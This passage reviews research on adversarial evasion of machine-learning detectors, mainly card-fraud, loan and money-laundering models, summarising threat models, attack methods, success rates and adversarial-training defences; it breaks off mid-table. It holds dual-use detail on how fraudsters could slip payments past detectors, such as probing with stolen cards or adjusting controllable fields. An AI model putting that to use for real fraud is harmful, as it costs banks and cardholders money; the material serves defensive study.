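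The 100 pages are not a reliable measure of how common evasion is. The team reports in its slides that there were 9,000 uncertain pages in July 2022 alone, and that it looked closely at only a small subset. More importantly, the uncertain pages would not include any that fooled the detector completely. An attacker who computed gradients would try to push the score well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, so a search of borderline cases is likely to miss the most skilful attacks. The team also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none involving optimised adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove no such attacks have occurred, and call for forensic methods that could identify them.

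Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and tested visual detectors on them after retraining the detectors on the same brands. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the tidier collections in earlier papers. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, so logo-based detectors had nothing to compare. Others had a logo in a different colour, or "FACEBOOK" in capitals and another font. Some attackers had removed the login form from the page to exploit a weakness in how the detector processed it.

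Ji and colleagues then made their own changes to the logos of 110 popular sites. Both simple edits and computed perturbations badly weakened the logo-based detectors, and perturbations computed for one detector also worked against others. Detectors that used the whole screenshot still flagged pages fairly reliably but had trouble identifying the brand.

Low-effort changes don't always work well. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, found that the most realistic evasion attempts reduced detection by only 3–10%, and that some detectors were unaffected. An attacker who puts up thousands of phishing pages may still find a small improvement worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort.

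### The dispute over realistic threat models

Apruzzese and colleagues argue from this evidence that researchers study the wrong attacker. They reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the attacker's own time and skill. Most attack papers counted queries instead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so a criminal in a hurry might reasonably prefer the attack with more queries.

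Their second complaint is that researchers attack models, while criminals have to get past whole systems. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The response is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it, or that a model was involved. HopSkipJump and similar attacks need a prompt answer to each query. Sign memory in cars is also outside the model and changes an attack's chances of success, although its designers presumably added it for drivers' convenience.

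Other researchers have made the same argument. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) said it was unclear how the standard test, robust accuracy on altered images, applies to vision models in use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack.

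Defenders of worst-case tests reply that these tests were never meant to describe a typical criminal. Eykholt and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the model so that their results could guide future defences, and they note that a real attacker could reverse-engineer a car's systems to get a close copy of its model. A defence that survives clumsy attacks may still fail when someone tries harder, as happened with the PDF detector that resisted the first attack on it in 2013.

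Gradients are also only a fast way to search for adversarial examples, so a model isn't necessarily safe just because criminals don't use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack but choose candidate changes at random and keep the best. Square Attack does this with images. If a white-box test finds adversarial examples close to nearly every input, an attacker with enough queries can find them without computing gradients.

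This reply is convincing for attacks within the perturbation budget, but most of what the phishers did lies outside it. Cropping a screenshot or deleting a logo is a very large change under L∞ or L2. A detector could have perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 and still miss a phishing page with no logo. The usual worst-case test therefore covers only small changes, and passing it is very weak evidence that a detector can withstand crude ones. A red team testing an image system needs to try both, and starting with the crude ones takes less effort.

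In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) consider the dispute from the model owner's perspective. They accept that laboratory threat models help researchers understand what models can do, but argue that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or because something other than machine learning would stop them more cheaply. They also doubt many supposedly real-world examples because it is often unclear who would want to carry out the attack, when a vandal who wants drivers to miss a stop sign, for example, can take it down.

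Their case rests partly on a calculation of when a robust model is worth having. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than normal models do. Suppose a normal model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, 1% of inputs are attacks, every attack fools the normal model, and the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 95% × 1% = 0.95 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs. These assumptions favour the robust model, and the calculation leaves out the cost of training it.

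But if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation allows the robust model to lose up to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by far more, giving a loan as an example. An ordinary borrower who should have been refused may still repay, or a court may recover the money, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Raff and colleagues also think fraud models are more likely to be attacked than models that never deal with customers.

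## How fraud models score transactions and what an attacker can change

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to a Nilson Report figure cited in *FraudBench* (2026). When a card thief makes a payment, the bank's software turns it into a list of numbers for the fraud model. The thief can't edit those numbers directly, the way a researcher edits the pixels of an image, and many of them depend on earlier payments that the thief didn't make and can't see.

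### From payment to decision

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system with five layers of checks, modelled on one that their industrial partner used every day. The first layer checks the card, including whether it is active and has enough money available. The second applies hand-written blocking rules, which use only the payment's own details. The real rules are secret, but a realistic one would deny any internet payment to an unsecured website. Both layers finish within milliseconds, and the bank authorises any payment that passes them.

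The system then computes the inputs for the remaining checks. Suppose the cardholder has already spent €35 that day and usually spends about €48 at a time.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount | €400 |
| Number of payments today | 2 |
| Total spent today | €435 |
| Difference from the usual amount | €352 |
| First payment to this merchant | Yes |

The amount is a *raw feature*, which comes directly from the payment. The other four are *aggregated features*, which the system computes by combining the payment with past ones. Fraud models rely heavily on aggregated features, which help them catch payments that look ordinary in themselves but are unusual for the customer. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, tested three sets of features on data from a large banking group. One set consisted of the amount and 26 aggregated features.

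The third layer is another set of hand-written rules, which can use the aggregated features. One rule might give 0.95 to any payment made less than an hour after a payment on another continent. The fourth layer is the machine-learning model, which estimates the probability of fraud. The fifth is a team of investigators, who phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, they block the card and check its other recent payments. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, some newer systems send the highest-scoring payments straight to the cardholder for confirmation, for example by text message.

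Investigators can check only a limited number of payments, so the threshold is often a rank instead of a fixed score. Carminati and colleagues assume that a bank can inspect the riskiest 1% of each month's transactions, or 10,000 out of a million. The score that triggers an inspection then depends on everyone else's payments, which makes it hard for an attacker to know how low a score must be to avoid one.

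Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system scores payments only after the bank has authorised them, so an approved payment doesn't show that the thief has fooled the model. Other designs use the model to decide whether to accept a payment. A red team needs to find out which design it is testing before it counts approved payments as successes.

Undetected fraud can also affect later versions of the model. Investigators label the payments they check, and customers report some of the others. After a set period, perhaps a month, the system labels the remaining payments as genuine and adds them to the training data.

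### Why tree ensembles are common

Many fraud models are tree ensembles, usually random forests or gradient-boosted trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees suit payment records because each test in a tree compares one feature with one threshold, so the model can use euros, counts and yes-or-no answers without putting them on a common scale. A sequence of tests can also pick out combinations, such as a large amount sent to a new recipient.

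Carminati and colleagues compared several models on the banking group's data.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 70.9% |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 93.6% | 69.0% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 34.1% |

The data contained no labelled frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones designed with banking experts. The table therefore shows how well each model detects the kinds of fraud those experts had in mind, and real frauds might produce a different ranking.

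A tree ensemble's score changes in steps. Reducing a payment from €400 to €390 may have no effect, while reducing it from €301 to €299 may cross a threshold in many trees. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't run PGD on the model directly, but can still use queries or a substitute model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 that carefully chosen inputs could evade tree ensembles, as *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) recounts.

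### What the attacker controls and knows

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features of a transaction x into three groups:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The attacker chooses the *controllable* features x_c, such as the amount, and can see but not change the *known* features x_k, such as the card number. The *unknown* features x_u include most aggregated features, because someone with a stolen card usually doesn't know how its owner spends money. Some unknown features are hidden from customers too, such as the average number of recent frauds at the payment terminal, an example from Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues' *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023).

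An attacker can change a feature without knowing its value. The €400 payment adds €400 to the day's total, but the thief doesn't know whether the total has risen from €0 to €400 or from €35 to €435. The same payment could therefore get a low score on one card and a high score on another.

Which features are unknown depends on the attacker. Carminati and colleagues assume that the attacker has a month of the victim's transactions, about 18 on average in their data, and can use them to estimate the aggregated features. Even this attacker fully controls only the amount and the time. Lunghi and colleagues object that getting this history usually requires infecting the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing a card and limits how many people an attacker can target.

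Both assumptions can be reasonable, because the two teams study different crimes. Carminati and colleagues study transfers from a victim's online bank account, where a criminal who has gained access can read the transaction history, whereas stealing a card doesn't give the thief that history. The threat model for a test should specify which of these crimes it covers, since the attacker may know a feature in one but not in the other.

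### Altered records and real transactions

Most attack algorithms change the numbers that a model receives. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible number lists the *feature space*, and the set of real objects behind them, such as programs or payments, the *problem space*. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features:

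φ(z) = x

An attacker who has found a useful list of features x′ still needs a real object z′ whose features φ(z′) equal x′ or come close. Pierazzi and colleagues call finding such an object the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. It is easy for an uploaded image, because the features are the pixels. For a payment, many spending histories can produce the same features, and some lists of features don't match any possible history.

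In the €400 example, an algorithm might lower "total spent today" from €435 to €300 without changing the amount. No real payment could produce that record, because a day's total can't be smaller than one of the payments in it. A similar problem arises with the time of day, which Carminati and colleagues represent as the cosine and sine of an angle so that 23:59 and 00:01 are close together. The squares of these two numbers always add up to 1. If an attack changes both numbers to 0.9, the squares add up to 1.62, which doesn't correspond to any time of day.

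*Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests attacks on data transformed by principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with mixtures of them. In its example, the attack fooled a logistic regression model by changing these mixed features by about 2.2 each, while the amount hardly changed. The paper concludes that such attacks target abstract features rather than the details of a transaction. But the example doesn't identify a payment that would produce the altered record, so it reveals something about the model's sensitivity but very little about what a thief could do.

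Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing a realistic attack should specify:

- *Available transformations*: the changes the attacker can make. For a payment, these may be only the amount and the time.
- *Preserved semantics*: what must stay the same. A malicious program must still do its harm, and a fraudulent payment must still make money for the thief.
- *Plausibility*: whether the result would look genuine to a person who inspected it.
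- *Robustness to preprocessing*: whether the attack survives steps outside the model. For a payment, these include the blocking rules.

Changing a real transaction often affects features the attacker didn't mean to change, called *side-effect features*. For example, splitting €400 into eight payments of €50 makes each amount look more ordinary but adds seven to the day's payment count.

Newer tests try to rule out impossible records automatically. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which infers rules from the data and marks altered records as infeasible if they break those rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) added constraints to HopSkipJump and found that they took little extra time. Without them, the attack had badly distorted the distribution of values in one category. Such checks would catch the impossible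 daily total, but a record can obey every rule in the data and still be one that a particular attacker can't produce. For example, a daily total of €410 is consistent with a €400 payment, but the attacker can't produce that total if the cardholder has already spent €35 that day.

The gap between altered records and real objects also matters when an owner retrains a model to resist evasion. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained detectors of malicious Android apps on altered feature lists and, separately, on apps they had actually modified. Detectors retrained on feature lists gained little or no protection against modified apps, and the difference between the two kinds of retraining reached 96% in the worst case. Fraud models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to assume resistance to impossible records carries over to possible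 ones.

The inverse feature-mapping problem doesn't always protect a model either. Pierazzi and colleagues overcame it for Android malware by inserting pieces of legitimate apps into malicious ones. They produced thousands of working evasive apps, each in a few minutes. An attacker can add a lot of code to a program without changing what it does, but a payment has only a few fields.

### How fraud differs from image attacks

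A card thief has no reason to keep changes small, as Biggio and Roli noted, and has less need than an image attacker to hide them from people. Investigators see only the payments with the highest scores, so they will probably miss a strange payment with a low score. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) add in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that it isn't clear what an imperceptible change to a payment would be. It is hard to say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is perceptible.

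A thief can't realistically make the thousands of queries that many image attacks use, because every query to a fraud detector is a real attempt at fraud. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a thief with a limited supply of cards has to choose between trying something new, which might work better, and repeating what has already worked.

The thief also learns less from each attempt. Investigators may block a card some time after the bank approved the payment, so an approval is only weak evidence of success. Banks also keep updating their models, so a method that worked last week may no longer work. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues note that an attacker with unlimited cards could avoid most of these difficulties by using each card once. They leave open how many cards a realistic attacker would need.

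### Costs and profits

Since money limits a fraudster more than visibility does, Kireev and colleagues measure changes by their cost. This is close to how Dalvi and colleagues modelled spammers in 2004, before image research made distance the usual measure. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of changing record x into x′. In the simplest version, the attacker has a fixed budget ε, now a sum of money, and looks for a feasible record that changes the model's decision F from the correct label y:

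F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. Features can be categorical or numerical, and raising a feature's value can cost more than lowering it.

A fixed budget treats a $50 fraud and a $2,000 fraud alike, although a thief would spend more to get the larger one through. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the *utility* of an attack as its gain g minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ:

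u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the attacker can't change the gain, this is the same as giving each fraud its own budget, g(x) − τ. An attacker who wants at least $10 of profit can spend up to $40 on the $50 fraud and up to $1,990 on the $2,000 one.

Suppose the €400 payment scores 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. The log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and must fall to zero. Suppose also that each euro adds 0.004 to the log-odds, including its effect on totals and averages. The thief can get below the threshold in two ways.

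| Change | Fall in log-odds | Amount taken | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the amount | 1.39 | €53 | €0 | €53 |
| Change another feature | 1.50 | €400 | €150 | €250 |

The first option requires a cut of 1.39 / 0.004 ≈ €347. The second changes the score by more than necessary and costs €150, but leaves almost five times as much profit. Choosing the option with the smallest change in score would favor the first. Counting changed inputs wouldn't distinguish them, because the thief directly changes one thing in each case. With a tree ensemble, the score would fall in steps, so the exact figures would differ.

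Kireev and colleagues tested their approach on three public datasets: about 600,000 online payments known as IEEE-CIS, 300,000 home-loan applications and 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots. For the payments, they allowed changes to three features and estimated the cost of each. Changing the type of device cost $0.10, changing the email domain $0.20 and changing the type of card $20. The gain was the amount of the payment. Costs don't have to rise in a straight line. In the loan data, raising an outside credit score from x to x′, on a scale from 0 to 1, cost

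$10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

so going from 0.5 to 0.75 cost the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

The attack changes one feature at a time, always making the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. With a budget of $10 per payment, it succeeded 45.3% of the time, averaged over logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network called TabNet. That budget is too small for a new card, so each success cost at most $0.30. A budget of $30 raised the success rate to 56.6%. Against TabNet, nearly every attempt could succeed, with an average profit of $125. Logistic regression was much harder to fool, but it classified only 62% of ordinary payments correctly.

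These profits are probably too high for a real thief. The attacker in the experiment could submit any record to the model and see its score, for free and as often as necessary. A thief who had to buy a $20 card for each of 100 trials would spend $2,000, far more than the profit on one average payment. A method that worked on many later payments might still be worth the expense. The experiment also treated the three features as independent of everything else, whereas a new card would bring its own spending history. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected cost of detection from the gain, which would deal with part of the problem.

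Their defence is a form of *adversarial training*, in which the model learns from records altered as an attacker would alter them. The search described above is too slow to repeat throughout training, so they use PGD to search a continuous set that approximates the possible changes. PGD requires a model with gradients, so this defence can't be used with the tree ensembles that many banks prefer.

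They compared the defence with a much simpler one, which is to remove every feature that the attacker can change.

| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Online payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For Twitter accounts, removing the features barely reduced accuracy, so the researchers didn't test anything more complicated. For payments and loans, adversarial training worked well when the simulated attacker was the right kind and had a large enough budget. A model trained against attackers with $10 to spend could still lose a lot of money to one with $1,000. Training the payment model against a $30 budget reduced its accuracy so much that removing the features was better.

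Training with the same budget for every record did little to protect the loan model from attackers who cared about profit, and at one setting it increased their profits. Training that gave more protection to valuable records worked better against these attackers and about as well against those with a fixed budget. In one case it reduced the attack success rate on loans by 40% without reducing accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend giving valuable records more protection when the model's owner doesn't know what the attacker wants.

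The owner still has to estimate the attacker's costs, though underestimating them is safe for security because the model is then trained against a stronger attacker than it will face. In most of the experiments, the attacker also couldn't change the payment amount, which a card thief can nearly always choose. When the attacker could change it, training still helped, but models trained to stop smaller profits were no longer consistently harder to exploit.

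## Experiments on evading fraud models

Published success rates for attacks on fraud models range from almost zero to 100%. Some models are harder to fool than others, but the experiments also differ in what the attacker can change and what counts as a success.

### Attacks made of real transactions

In 2020, Carminati and colleagues ran the most detailed test on real banking data. They had 548,833 transactions from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15, all from one banking group, and added artificial frauds to both datasets. They trained six detectors on the later dataset and attacked them in its final month.

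Their attacker, who has taken over a victim's online bank account, works in four steps:

1. Train a substitute model, a random forest, on a bank's transactions.
2. Read the victim's last month of transactions and choose how much to steal with each transfer.
3. Calculate the aggregated features that such a transfer would have at various times.
4. Make only the transfers that the substitute model classifies as legitimate.

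The attacker starts from a possible transfer and works out its features, which avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem of finding a transfer that matches chosen features. The researchers tried three plans: 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim, 10 of €10,000, and 5 of €15,000.

The table shows the results for the attacker with the least knowledge, who trained the substitute on the older transactions and didn't know the detector's features or algorithm. The ranges cover the three plans.

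| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attacker's transfers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% |
| Random forest with anomaly detection | 10.3% | 54–84% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer, a system the bank used | 88.5% | 75–95% |

The evasion rates partly reflect how many ordinary frauds each detector already missed. Logistic regression let through nearly every transfer in the attack, but it had already missed more than half of the ordinary frauds. Banksealer did so badly on ordinary frauds that the attack made little difference. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious. The random forest is more worrying because it caught almost every ordinary fraud but missed most of those in the attack.

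The evasion rate counts single transfers, but a criminal following one of these plans makes several. The random forest caught at least one transfer in 93% of attacks using the €2,500 plan and 68% of those using the €15,000 plan. Carminati and colleagues therefore consider the method very risky for a real criminal. Their estimates of the money stolen count every transfer the detector missed, even if it had already caught another from the same account, so a bank that froze the account after the first alert would lose less than they estimate.

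Knowing more about the detector barely helped. Against the random forest, the evasion rate was 57–59% for an attacker with the bank's own training data and 52–65% for one who knew which features the detector used. The least informed attacker may already have known a lot, because the older transactions came from the same bank, and the substitute and the detectors all learned from artificial frauds designed in the same way. An attacker with another bank's data might do much worse.

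An attacker with full knowledge ran an exact copy of the detector and made only the transfers that the copy passed, so every transfer evaded detection. Against the random forest, only 32% of the planned €15,000 transfers passed this check, and the attacker stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen without inside knowledge. Under the other two plans, full knowledge increased the amount stolen. Against logistic regression, the same attacker stole €23.2 million with the €15,000 plan, so using the random forest instead cut the bank's worst loss by about two-thirds.

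Few criminals have a bank's data to train on. FRAUD-RLA, which Lunghi and colleagues published in 2025, instead uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. For each stolen card, the program takes the known features as input, draws values for the controllable ones from a probability distribution, and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the detector blocks it, and the program then adjusts the distribution.

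Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated card payments. In the most realistic setting, the attacker could not see or set any feature based on the history of the customer or the payment terminal. The table gives the average success rate from the first attempt onwards.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 18% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
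| Neural network | 19% | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The two detectors caught ordinary frauds equally well, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference. The attack raised the share of frauds that the random forest missed by only about 10 percentage points, and imitating genuine payments worked almost as well, at 26%. When the attacker could set every feature, success against the forest rose to 75%. This suggests that the forest relied mostly on features that a thief can't set, while the network gave too much weight to features that a thief can.

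Each failed attempt also loses the thief a card, because the detector blocks the card along with the payment. A thief attacking the network would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts and very few after that. One attacking the forest would lose nearly 2,900 cards in 4,000 attempts.

Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a working bank. First, half of the payments in the data were fraudulent. The forest's precision of 95% and recall of 82% imply a false positive rate of about 4.3%, or about 43,000 false alarms per million legitimate payments. A bank would have to raise the threshold and would then miss more frauds of every kind, so 28% is probably too low. Second, the reward ignores the amount, so the program gets the same reward for a €1 payment as for a €1,000 one.

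Lunghi and colleagues also used a public dataset of real European card payments from 2013, anonymised by principal component analysis. They chose at random which components the attacker controlled. The success rate against a random forest was 91% when the attacker controlled all the components and 64% when the attacker controlled a quarter of them. The comparison shows that attackers succeed more often with more control, but a thief could not set any of these components.

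### Altered records and live systems

Most other studies alter the record that the model receives rather than the transaction itself. Carminati and colleagues also tried this, assuming a bank insider who could edit the aggregated features. A gradient-based attack evaded a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records also evaded a random forest. The changes were large, and the researchers doubted that a criminal could find real transfers to match them.

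Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, found that such a test can also fail simply because the attack software and the model use different thresholds. They trained an XGBoost model on German Credit, a public collection of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.192, because a threshold of 0.5 would have missed most of the rejected ones. The attack software used a threshold of 0.5. It stopped as soon as the score fell below that, while the model was still flagging the application, so its success rate was 0%.

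Three attacks (ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump) succeeded every time once the researchers gave the software the real threshold. A red team using the default settings would have reported that the model was robust.

Many of the successful records were impossible, though. With HopSkipJump, 87% of the values were unrealistic, such as a yes-or-no field set between yes and no. Cartella and colleagues then made the attacks round each value to a valid one and leave four fields unchanged, including age and credit history. All three attacks still succeeded on every application. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender could probably verify that field, so the attack might fail in practice.

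The researchers also tried to make the changes less obvious to a human reviewer. They guessed which 10 of the 20 fields a reviewer would look at and penalized the attack more heavily for changing them. Over the whole test, the Boundary Attack then changed those fields 214 times instead of 592.

Finally, they repeated the process on an unnamed fraud detector in commercial use. They prepared 44 fraudulent transactions with a substitute model and submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower score than before, but accepted only 6 (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Much of the fall from the 100% success rate in the laboratory is probably because those attacks could query the target as often as necessary, while these had to work the first time. The data and model were also different. Even 13.6% is serious for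 a system that handles real money, because an attacker can submit more than 44 transactions.

*Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports a more striking result, but one with much less practical meaning. It uses the 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 are frauds. A logistic regression model caught 92% of the frauds in the test set. After the fast gradient sign method changed each fraud with a budget of 2.2, the model caught 56%. Of the altered records that fooled this model, 94% also fooled a random forest.

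A red team could not report this as a finding, because the attack changed all 28 anonymised components directly rather than altering a payment. The 94% also covers only the 36 records that had already evaded logistic regression, 34 of which evaded the second model too. Logistic regression had originally caught about 90 frauds, so only about 38% of those got past both models.

Recall also stayed at 56% at every budget above 2.2. This is odd for logistic regression, where a larger budget should always lower a fraud's score further. The paper suggests that larger changes push records too far from the original data, but this would not stop a linear model's score from falling. The cause may be the rounding problem that Carlini and Wagner found in defensive distillation, which would leave the attack with no gradient to follow for some frauds. If so, a better attack would have reduced recall further.

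### Building the rules into the attack

A tester who wants only possible records can run an ordinary attack and throw away the impossible results, or make the attack obey the rules from the start. Earlier researchers had built tools for the second approach. As *FraudBench* describes them, CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent) extends PGD to tables with rules, and TabularBench compares deep-learning models under attacks of this kind. *FraudBench* itself, from 2026, adds tree models and limits on what a fraudster can change. It attacks the same models under four sets of conditions:

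- *Protocol A*: the attack may change any feature within the budget and ignores the rules.
- *Protocol B*: the tester takes the records from A and discards those that break a rule.
- *Protocol C1*: the attack repairs the record after every step so that it obeys certain rules.
- *Protocol C2*: the attack also leaves alone every feature that the attacker couldn't change.

The table shows how many altered records obeyed all the rules and changed a neural network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

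| Data | Records tested (approx.) | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 26,800 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 11,800 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 25,900 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The loan records must satisfy an equation. If r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months,

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

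A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,900, the instalment must fall to $328.82. An ordinary attack moves the two numbers separately, each in whichever direction changes the score most, so they almost never match. Filtering out the mismatches afterwards leaves only 3.7 successes, which makes the model look safe. C1 instead recalculates the instalment after each step, and the attack continues from there.

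C2 restricts the attacker more than C1 but produced more successes, because C1 repairs the instalment without fixing violations of some other rules, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The published rates imply that C1 changed about 2,830 predictions, almost the same number as C2, but about a quarter of the records C1 altered to do so broke some other rule. C2 left the features behind those rules alone, so every record was valid. Losing access to those features made almost no difference to the number of changed predictions, because the features that a borrower can influence were enough.

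The results for online payments were different. The main rule for this data concerns categories such as card type, which a model stores as several numbers, with 1 for the right type and 0 for the rest. An ordinary attack turns these into impossible mixtures. C1 repaired them by setting the largest number to 1 and the others to 0, which made 93.7 successes possible. C2 then froze the features that belong to the payment company's own systems, and only 4.3 successes remained, so most of the useful information was in features that a customer can't change.

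*FraudBench* counts any changed prediction, including a good loan that the model now rejects, so these counts are not the number of frauds approved. The loan model was also weak. Its PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was 0.308 on unaltered loans, compared with about 0.20 for loans in random order. The scores of good and bad loans were probably close together, so small changes could easily move a loan across the threshold.

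The budget makes some attacks look harder than they are. Each number could change by at most 0.1, measured in standard deviations for ordinary quantities. In the 1s and 0s that encode a category, a 1 could therefore fall only to 0.9 and a 0 could rise only to 0.1, so C1's repair always restored the original category. The attack could never change the card type, which a real thief can do by using a different card. The frozen features also stay the same when the amount changes, although a real payment would alter the customer's totals.

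*FraudBench* compares three kinds of model with Square Attack, under protocols A and B only. On the online payments, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC under A, at 0.109, and XGBoost the lowest, at 0.037, about what random ordering would give. Under B the order reversed, with XGBoost at 0.548 and the network at 0.432. But B had removed most of the successful attacks, so its ranking mostly shows which model is better at ordinary fraud detection. A bank would need results from C2 on all three models to choose between them.

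The choice of attack could matter even more than the model. On the European card payments, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, without a fixed limit on its size, so it may have made larger changes than Square Attack. The test set contained only about ten frauds, so every figure for these payments is unreliable.

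### Loan applicants and money launderers

Two studies from autumn 2026 apply similar attacks to other financial crimes. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used almost 400,000 Lending Club loans to simulate applicants who misreport their finances. The attacks could change only a few fields, including income, debt-to-income ratio, and the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards.

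The researchers mainly report ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random unpaid one. Gradient attacks lowered it from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. The damage was greater with a threshold, which a lender has to apply. A transformer caught 76% of bad loans before the attacks and 51% after the most effective one, DeepFool, which looks for a small change to a loan's data that moves it across the model's decision boundary.

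An applicant may not be able to make these changes. Balances on revolving credit usually come from a credit bureau, and *FraudBench* treats such records as ones a borrower cannot alter. The main budget also allowed changes of up to a tenth of each field's range. The highest income in the data was $8.7 million before the researchers removed outliers, so a change of a tenth of the range might mean misstating income by a very large amount.

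Evidence of money laundering lies in the pattern of transfers between accounts as well as in each transfer's details. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attacked a *graph neural network*, a model that treats accounts as points and transfers as links, and passes information along the links. Their launderers could change which criminal account received an illegal transfer, but not its sender, amount or date. They also could not alter honest customers' transfers or add new transfers.

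A choice between accounts has no gradient, so the attack gives each transfer a probability of being redirected and each possible recipient a probability of receiving it. It adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, draws 50 complete plans from them, and keeps the one that does the most damage. On synthetic data from IBM, the attack lowered the model's PR-AUC by up to a fifth when the launderers redirected as many as half of their transfers. When they redirected 5% or fewer, PR-AUC fell by less than 5%. Redirecting the same number of transfers at random did much less damage, so the attack found real weaknesses in the model.

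This attacker also knows the model, sees every transfer in the network and directs all the criminal accounts, as if one gang controlled them. They can redirect money freely, though a real launderer needs to trust the new recipient. Given these advantages, a loss of one-fifth is fairly reassuring about this model, at least on synthetic data.

### What the defences achieved

*FraudBench*, Niewzwaag and colleagues, and Heijmans and colleagues all tried adversarial training. In *FraudBench* it was the best defence for the neural network on the three collections with rules. The table gives PR-AUC, with attacks under protocol C2.

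| Data | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
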